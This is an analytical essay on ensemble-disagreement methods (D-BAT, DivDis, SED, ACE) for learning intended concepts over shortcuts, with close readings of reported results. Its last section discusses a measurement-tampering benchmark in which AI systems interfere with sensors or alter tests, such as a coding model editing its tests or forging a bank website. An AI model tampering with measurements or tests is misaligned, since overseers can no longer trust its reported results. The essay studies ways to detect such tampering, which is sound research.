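None of these three studies trained a second head, and hardly any work directly tests one on texture against shape. Pagliardini and colleagues explain D-BAT with an example in which the first model relies on texture, so the second has to disagree with it and may turn to shape. But none of their six main datasets contrasts the two cues. The coloured shapes described earlier varied in colour, size, shape and orientation, but had no texture.

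One could run the experiment with existing images by labeling ordinary photographs of cats and elephants and using the repainted pictures as unlabeled target data. But repainted pictures don't look like photographs, and a head could exploit this difference.

### Telling the two sources apart

The earlier warning from Pagliardini and colleagues applies here, because telling photographs from repainted pictures may be easier than learning a new cue. We call it *source detection* when the second head keeps the first head's rule on pictures that look like the labeled ones and uses a different rule on the others.

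Suppose the labeled photographs show cats with fur and elephants with wrinkled skin, and the first head follows the texture. The unlabeled pictures are repainted. In one version, every repainted picture combines the shape of one animal with the texture of the other, which gives a mix rate of 1. In the other version, half of the repainted pictures have matching shape and texture, so the mix rate is 0.5. Consider three possible second heads:

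| Rule for photographs | Rule for repainted pictures | D-BAT penalty, mix rate 1 | D-BAT penalty, mix rate 0.5 | Mutual information, mix rate 1 | Mutual information, mix rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | 0.02 | 1.97 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Texture | Opposite of texture | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Texture | "Cat" if the picture is bright | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0 | 0 |

(As before, the D-BAT penalties assume heads that are 99% certain, and the mutual information assumes complete certainty. Brightness is unrelated to the other cues and splits the pictures evenly.)

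All three heads fit every labeled photograph. At a mix rate of 1, the second head has the same D-BAT loss as the shape head, so training should find whichever is easier to learn. The two heads also give the same answers on the repainted pictures. The second head calls a cat in elephant skin a cat because it detects the elephant skin and gives the opposite answer. On the original measure it would score 100% for shape, although all it has learned about shape, if anything, is what it needs to spot a repainted picture.

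At a mix rate of 0.5, the second head beats the shape head by a wide margin. DivDis penalises this inversion but doesn't penalise the brightness head, whose predictions are independent of texture and balanced between the classes. Requiring independence therefore doesn't rule out source detection.

A small weight on the diversity term offers less protection here than it did on the digit-and-photograph pictures. There, a head that inverted the digit also misclassified the labeled pictures, but a head that recognises the source avoids this. With D-BAT and a weight of $\alpha$, its loss at a mix rate of 0.5 is about $0.01+0.02\alpha$, which is lower than the shape head's $0.01+1.97\alpha$ for every positive $\alpha$. A small weight can still help in practice, because learning to detect the source then reduces the loss by less.

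One could expose the second head by testing it on repainted pictures whose shape and texture match, because it would get them all wrong. The brightness head would get about half right.

Unlabeled images from another source don't always lead to source detection. In another experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues used labeled pictures of digits from 0 to 4, each digit in its own colour, and unlabeled pictures of digits from 5 to 9 in random colours. They tested the models on digits from 0 to 4 in random colours. A head that used colour for the low digits and something else for the high ones would have scored about 20%. The better D-BAT model scored 90.1%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary training, so it must have used the digits' shapes. The two sets differed only in which digits they contained, so detecting the source meant recognising those shapes, which was the intended concept.

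Other researchers use much the same training to detect a change of source. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains a classifier to agree with an existing one on labeled data and disagree with it on an unlabeled test set. If both sets have the same distribution, prolonged training to disagree lowers the classifier's accuracy on new pictures from that distribution. The paper reports such losses with small test sets and monitors accuracy on validation data to guard against them. If the distributions differ, disagreement should be easier, so it is evidence that the new pictures are different, but it doesn't show that the classifier has found a second concept.

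### Slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17 contains small images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to decide whether each image contains a tumour. The training, validation and test images come from different hospitals. Staining and scanning can vary between hospitals, so a network could easily identify the source from colour, and networks trained on medical images tend to rely on colour anyway.

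Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on about 456,000 labeled pictures, plus unlabeled ones from the validation hospital. Its better head reached 90.4% accuracy on the test hospital. NoisyStudent, which trains a network on guessed labels for the unlabeled pictures, reached 86.7%, and four other methods scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. The method from *Predicting is not Understanding* scored 82.5%.

Pagliardini and colleagues report 80.3% for ordinary training. D-BAT reached 88.8% with unlabeled images from the validation hospital and 93.1% with unlabeled images from the test hospital. The 88.8% result is the fair comparison for DivDis, and the two differ by about as much as results vary between runs.

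The D-BAT result shows that the second model did not simply reverse the first model's answers throughout the test hospital. The first model was 80.3% accurate there, so reversing all its answers would have given an accuracy of about 20%, whereas the second model reached 93.1%. With these accuracies, the two models must give the same answer for at least 73% of the pictures. Pagliardini and colleagues wanted only weak disagreement here, because the first model was already mostly right and a strong penalty for agreement would have forced the second one into errors.

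The best $\alpha$ was one millionth, the smallest value they tried. With that weight, an unlabeled picture on which both models are 99% sure of the same answer adds about 0.000004 to the loss. A labeled picture that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence adds 0.01, about 2,500 times as much. A 13-point rise in accuracy is surprising with such a weak penalty. One possible explanation is that the network adapted to the new hospital's colours, independently of the penalty. A ResNet-50 normally rescales its internal signals using averages that it collects during training, and the unlabeled pictures may have contributed to those averages. Training with the same pictures and an $\alpha$ of zero would test this.

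For DivDis, the unreported head matters as much as the better one. Suppose the two heads' predictions are independent on slides from a new hospital, as the loss requires, and each head predicts "tumour" for half of the slides. The heads then agree on half of the slides, so if one is 90.4% accurate, the other must be between about 40% and 60% accurate. That second head would fit the labeled slides but do little better than guessing on the new ones. It might follow a stain that indicates tumours only at the original hospitals, or it might detect the new hospital and switch to an unrelated rule. Recolouring labeled slides to look like the new hospital's would help to distinguish these explanations, because a head that detects the source by its colour should change its predictions when only the colours change.

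Lee and colleagues report only accuracy for Camelyon17, and nobody has specified a shortcut in that dataset to score the heads against. The result therefore shows that one head is good at finding tumours in slides from a new hospital, but not which property of the tissue it uses. That property may well be a texture, such as the pattern of the cells, and texture could be the intended concept in this task.

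### Disagreement on ImageNet without target pictures

With no second source, a head has no difference in style to detect. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, tried this on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Their method, SED, makes models disagree on the training pictures that they find hard. Each picture's disagreement penalty has the weight

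$$w_n=\frac{\ell_n}{\bar\ell^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the loss of the whole ensemble on picture $n$ and $\bar\ell$ is the average loss in the batch. If the average is 0.5, a hard picture with a loss of 2 has a weight of 8, and an easy one with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.4. Early in training, when the average loss is high, all the weights tend to be low, so the models learn the task before they diverge.

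The program uses D-BAT's penalty. To save time, it applies the penalty to one random pair of models per batch and trains only the last two layers of each model on top of a shared, frozen vision transformer. The models can therefore use only features that the pretrained network already has.

When the cues are completely correlated, even the hard training pictures can't separate them, so any disagreement between heads on those pictures means that at least one head contradicts a label. SED can help when a few training pictures do separate the cues. On ordinary Waterbirds, which has such pictures, it raised the worst-group accuracy of the best of four models from 76.5% to about 83%.

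Rubinstein and colleagues tested the ImageNet models on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as drawings, paintings and other renditions. A single ordinary model got 44.7% right. Averaging the answers of five ordinary models trained under varied settings gave 46.5%, while averaging five SED models gave 48.7% and averaging 50 gave 53.8%. When the researchers instead picked the best individual model, ordinary training with varied settings was at least as good as SED, and its best model scored 45.4%. SED's benefit therefore came from combining models, which doesn't require any one of them to have learned the intended concept.

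The heads could still have learned to detect unusual pictures. In a version chosen for recognising unfamiliar classes, five models gave an average of 1.36 different answers to an ordinary validation photograph, but 4.68 to photographs from iNaturalist, whose classes don't occur in ImageNet. Models that use different cues would produce this result, but so would models that detect an unfamiliar picture and then give different answers to it. In a version chosen for detecting blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded pictures, the five models gave five different answers to almost every picture, including ordinary ones, and their accuracy on ordinary photographs was 1.0%.

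Rubinstein and colleagues also trained models with the D-BAT and DivDis losses using ImageNet-R as the unlabeled data, so the two sources again differed visibly. The DivDis ensemble then scored 41.8% on ImageNet-R, almost three points below the single ordinary model, although its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at about 85%. With unlabeled pictures from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, it scored 45.2% on ImageNet-R. The DivDis heads thus did worse on renditions when they had been trained to disagree on them, which would be consistent with the heads learning to recognise that style and change their answers. Some heads could also have switched to cues that work for photographs but not for drawings. With the D-BAT loss, the score was 45.2% for either set of unlabeled pictures.

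## Choosing a head when the intended concept may be missing

Most of the accuracies in the earlier sections are for the better of two heads. Using that head requires identifying it, and the labeled training pictures can't help with this because every head fits them. Lee and colleagues propose three ways to choose.

In *active querying*, the program ranks the target pictures by how far apart the heads' predicted probabilities are, a person labels the top few, and the program keeps the head that gets most of them right. In *random querying*, a person labels a random sample of the target pictures. Many of these labels are wasted on pictures where the heads agree, but the person can label them before training. A third method needs no labels from the target data. A person looks at heat maps of the training pictures and picks the head that responds to the right part of the image.

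### How many labels a choice needs

For random querying, Lee and colleagues prove a bound. Let $N$ be the number of heads, $\Delta$ the gap in error between the two best heads, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of not choosing the best one. It is then enough to label

$$m=\frac{2(\log 2N-\log\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random pictures. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample is likely to stray from the true average. A head's measured error is off by more than $\Delta/2$ with a probability of at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. If no head's error is off by that much, the best head still comes first. Adding up the probabilities for all $N$ heads gives $2Ne^{-m\Delta^2/2}$, and setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the formula. (The paper's proof states the relation between a wrong choice and these sampling errors the wrong way round, but the formula is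 correct.)

With $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives these numbers of labels:

| Heads | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 219 | 3,506 |
| 5 | 42 | 265 | 4,239 |
| 64 | 63 | 392 | 6,278 |

Going from 2 heads to 64 less than doubles the number of labels needed, because $N$ appears only inside a logarithm. The accuracy gap between heads affects that number far more, although choosing the wrong one of two heads that differ by 0.05 lowers accuracy by only five points.

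In practice, far fewer labels are enough than the bound requires. Lee and colleagues use 16 actively chosen labels by default. On the digit-and-photograph pictures, a single active label or 32 random ones were enough to identify the better head. That head scored about 75% on the photographs and a digit head scores 50%, so the bound would require about 140 labels. Active labels are efficient because, with two classes, exactly one of two disagreeing heads is right about each disputed picture. The most disputed pictures are not a random sample, so the proof doesn't cover active labels, and a head's score on them is not an estimate of its accuracy on the target data as a whole.

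Lee and colleagues also tested two ways of using the labels for training: ordinary training and the last-layer refitting that Kirichenko and colleagues used on Waterbirds. DivDis did better with 4 labeled target pictures than either method did with 128, the most they tried. Choosing between two finished rules takes much less information than learning one. But unlike choosing, refitting can produce a classifier that wasn't among the options.

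### When every head is wrong

Benoit and colleagues write that if no head has learned the intended concept, the selection stage "cannot make up for it". They assume in their experiments that the best head is always chosen, so better selection could not raise the low scores they report on birds and CIFAR-10.

The selection stage selects a head even if none has learned the intended concept. Take the earlier example in which each picture contains a digit, a colour and an object, all eight combinations are equally common in the target data, and the object is the intended concept. Suppose that one head follows the digit and the other follows the colour. On disputed pictures, each head is right about the object half of the time. With 16 active labels, the heads tie about 20% of the time. The higher score averages 9.6 out of 16, or 60%, but the selected head is still no better than guessing at recognising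 the object.

In this case, the low winning score is the sign that both heads missed the intended concept. A perfect object head would get all 16 examples right, while the better of these two heads gets 12 or more right only 8% of the time. The other head's score adds no information, because the two scores always sum to 16.

But a head that relies on a shortcut can also outscore the others by a wide margin. If the colour matches the object in 75% of the target pictures and the digit is unrelated to both, the colour head gets about 12 of the 16 right and looks like a mediocre object classifier. The source-detecting head described earlier, which reverses the texture rule on repainted pictures, would get all 16 right at a mix rate of 1.

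A better check is to label some pictures on which the heads *agree*. If either head has learned the intended concept, their shared answer should be right. In the example with equally common combinations, the digit and colour heads agree on half of the pictures and are wrong about half of those, so labelling five of the pictures they agree on would reveal at least one mistake 97% of the time. Active querying never selects these pictures, while random querying includes some by chance. The check only works if the target data contains pictures in which the shortcuts match each other but not the intended concept.

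In one real case, Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on the four-tile collages, using collages with unrelated tiles as target data. The table shows the best accuracy of any head on each tile.

| | Handwritten digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Only this tile predicts the label | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

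If the vehicle is the intended concept, the best of the four heads is only 53.4% accurate. If the other three are guessing, the accuracy gap is 0.034, and the bound requires about 8,800 random labels to identify the best head. When no head scores well and there is still no clear winner after many labels, the intended concept is probably missing.

The result on chest X-rays is harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues gave DivDis unlabeled X-rays, half with a drain and half without, and used 16 labels to choose between two heads. They measured the chance that a classifier gives a patient with a collapsed lung a higher score than a patient without one. For untreated patients, who have no drain, this was 0.717 with ordinary training and 0.737 with DivDis. For patients with a drain, it was about 0.90 with both. The chosen head is slightly better on untreated patients, who are the ones who matter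 here, but the large remaining gap between the two groups suggests that it may still rely on the drain. The gap could also arise because untreated patients are harder to diagnose, for example if their lungs have collapsed less.

### Looking instead of labeling

Heat maps can separate cues in different places, such as a digit and a photograph, but not an object's colour from its shape. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison by using datasets such as ImageNet and COCO, in which people have already marked where the objects are. This could plausibly separate a bird head from a background head, but a head that recognises trucks by their paint would also pass, because the paint is on the truck.

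When cues overlap, a person may learn more from the pictures on which the heads disagree than from heat maps. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old and probably untrue story about a military network that was supposed to detect tanks but learned the weather. They trained a classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark ones, and it learned brightness. Aligned AI's method then produced a second classifier. To see how the two differed, they looked at the two unlabeled pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most strongly, and concluded that the second classifier was detecting tanks. Since brightness affects the tank as well as its surroundings, a heat map might have highlighted the tank for both classifiers.

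Two pictures are weak evidence, because a scene with a tank may also differ from a forest in its open ground or tyre tracks. Leask and colleagues report that the second classifier also sorted the unlabeled pictures correctly, but they give no accuracy figure. The method also depends on a person recognising the pattern. Many of the labelings Atanov and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 had no obvious interpretation, so a person would not recognise the pattern if a head followed one of them.

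### The case for listing candidates

Stuart Armstrong, one of the developers of ACE, thinks choosing between candidate goals is easier than producing them. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, he describes an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The reward fits two goals, making people happy and making videos of happy people. If the AI is undecided between those two, Armstrong says, most of the problem is already solved. Someone can tell it which goal is right, or it can pursue a cautious mixture of both. Most machine-learning methods produce only one candidate, so they never reach this choice.

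Armstrong accepts that the video goal fits the data best, but argues that real human happiness should rank fairly high among the alternatives for a system with a good model of the world. Real happiness also explains the videos, much more easily than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter would. He says he strongly believes that it will rank high but has not proved it. Pagliardini and colleagues similarly hope that the best hypothesis is among the simplest few.

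Armstrong's example shows how long the list could get. Pictures in one class show two handwritten 0s, one above the other, and pictures in the other class show two 1s. People see two cues, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network has hundreds, because each curve of each digit is enough to classify the picture. Armstrong says the unlabeled data determine which of these cues are worth separating. If the target pictures contain a 0 above a 1, the useful cues are the whole digits, and if they contain digits with swapped halves, the useful cues are the halves. This fits the collage experiments of Teney and colleagues, in which networks trained one after another without target data kept finding new pixels of the same digit.

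Armstrong regards asking a person to choose as a stopgap for current systems. One alternative is a cautious mixture of the candidate goals, such as the sum of their logarithms, which keeps any one goal from falling close to zero. A classifier could do something similar by answering only when its heads agree. Neither approach protects a concept that is missing from the list. In the example with digit and colour heads, this classifier would answer half the pictures and get half of those wrong.

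The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised the separate problem of candidates that fit all past data and then reverse. For instance, a person might want a high bank balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, and a low one after that. Armstrong would ignore such candidates unless evidence pointed to a reversal, partly because they are more complex and partly because human values rarely behave like that. This is reasonable for human values, but a disagreement loss doesn't exclude reversals. A head that flips its rule when the pictures come from a new source is such a candidate, and D-BAT's penalty can favour it over the intended concept.

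### Gaps between clusters

Daniels and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect human concepts from ACE. ACE trains its heads on definite answers, 0 or 1, for the pictures it selects. A head lowers its loss by becoming more certain about those pictures, which pushes the boundary between its two answers away from them and into regions with little data. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in such regions too. Few animals are halfway between a cow and a camel, so pictures of the two should form clusters with a gap between them. They link this assumption to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that many learners would arrive at the same categories.

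The assumption would help to exclude some wrong answers. With cows and camels on grass and sand, the pictures might form four clusters. ACE discourages a head that blends the two cues and splits a cluster down the middle, because that head would be uncertain about many pictures. But one head could answer "camel" only if both the animal and the background indicate it, while another answers "camel" if either does. Both heads' boundaries run between clusters, and the heads disagree on every mismatched picture, always in the same direction. ACE's basic form excludes this pair because it requires disagreements in both directions. The pooled form, which Daniels and colleagues used for Waterbirds and CelebA, allows the pair to reach a loss of zero.

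Even if every human concept has a gap at its boundary, many gaps may not correspond to any human concept. Pictures with a blue sky could form a cluster just as easily as pictures of camels.

One of the two fundamental limitations that Daniels and colleagues name is that heads may disagree based on unrelated features. They suggest adding a penalty that makes the network represent labeled and unlabeled data more similarly, which might make heads less likely to detect which set an example came from. The penalty would be less useful against a second shortcut present in both sets, such as colour in the three-cue example.

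ACE is also sensitive to the lower bound on the mix rate. To choose the bound without labels, Daniels and colleagues run ACE with many values and compare the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise because ACE has to make its heads disagree on pictures where the cues agree. The signal was very strong on artificial pictures and moderate on birds and faces. Their proposed cut-off is ad hoc, though, and they picked it using the true mix rates and test results. A low loss also doesn't show that one of the heads has learned the intended concept, since a digit head and a colour head can achieve it too.

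If the concept is missing, training more heads may not recover it, even though the bound shows that choosing among them would take few labels. Four heads did better than two on the collages, where the number of cues was known, but extra heads barely helped on Waterbirds. Benoit and colleagues also prove that thousands of heads can be diverse and still do no better than guessing.

### What happened and what the sensors report

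Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on a problem in which the intended concept is what really happened and the shortcut is the sensor readings. The test comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), which considers AI systems that are trained to produce good measurements and might interfere with the measurements instead of doing their task. For example, a coding model might alter the tests its code is supposed to pass.

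Each dataset has a *trusted* part, in which the measurements are always right, and a harder *untrusted* part, in which some are wrong. In the trusted part, the outcome is good exactly when every measurement indicates that it is. In the untrusted part, an example with good measurements is a *real positive* if the outcome was good and a *fake positive* if it was bad. A classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. A head that only follows the measurements can't tell the two apart, so it scores about 0.5.

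Daniels and colleagues used two of the four datasets, both of which consist of text:

- **Diamond in a vault** contains short computer programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, after the protector has rewritten the code that reports the shine and the description.
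- **Generated stories** contains stories by GPT-4 about an AI that has to make a certain profit. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records. GPT-4 also decides whether the money is really there, so the "truth" is a language model's judgement.

ACE and DivDis each trained two heads on the trusted labels and treated the untrusted texts as unlabeled. For ACE, Daniels and colleagues assumed that nobody tampers when the outcome is good, so the heads should disagree in only one way, with one answering "the measurements are good" and the other "the outcome is bad". They therefore dropped the opposite disagreement from the loss. They can also choose a head without any labels, because the intended head is the one that answers "bad" when the heads disagree.

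Few tasks offer such a hint. In HappyFaces, for example, a smiling face can carry the word SAD and an unsmiling one the word HAPPY, so the direction of a disagreement doesn't show which head uses the expression. The hint is also imperfect for Roger and colleagues' stories, because in some of them an outsider tries to make a successful AI look unsuccessful.

The best method on both datasets was *probing for evidence of tampering*, from Roger and colleagues. It uses texts with contradictory measurements, such as a forged bank website followed by an honest answer on the phone. It trains a simple classifier on a network's internal features to recognise these failed attempts at tampering, then uses it to find the same signs in texts where all the measurements are good. In the runs by Daniels and colleagues, it scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of it on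 the diamonds. On the stories, ACE was further behind but still well ahead of two baselines, one trained only on the trusted texts and the other trained to predict the measurements. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories.

ACE's result is impressive because the method didn't use the contradictions between measurements. Daniels and colleagues suggest that it could therefore help against an AI that never leaves traces of failed tampering. The two datasets they left out would have been a good test of this, since Roger and colleagues say that neither contains strong evidence of failed tampering. ACE got some help from its lower bound of 0.1, which was close to the true share of fake positives.

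A high score doesn't prove that the head tracks the diamond. It may have learned to recognise tampering, or just unfamiliar code. Roger and colleagues tested the second possibility with a classifier trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, which is a form of source detection. It beat the simple baselines on both datasets, because fake positives tend to look stranger than real ones. For the diamond test, they also removed programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been good without it. These programs would best distinguish a tampering detector from a diamond detector, since a tampering detector might flag them even though the diamond is still in the vault. Roger and colleagues removed them deliberately, because the two detectors are equally useful for removing the incentive to tamper.
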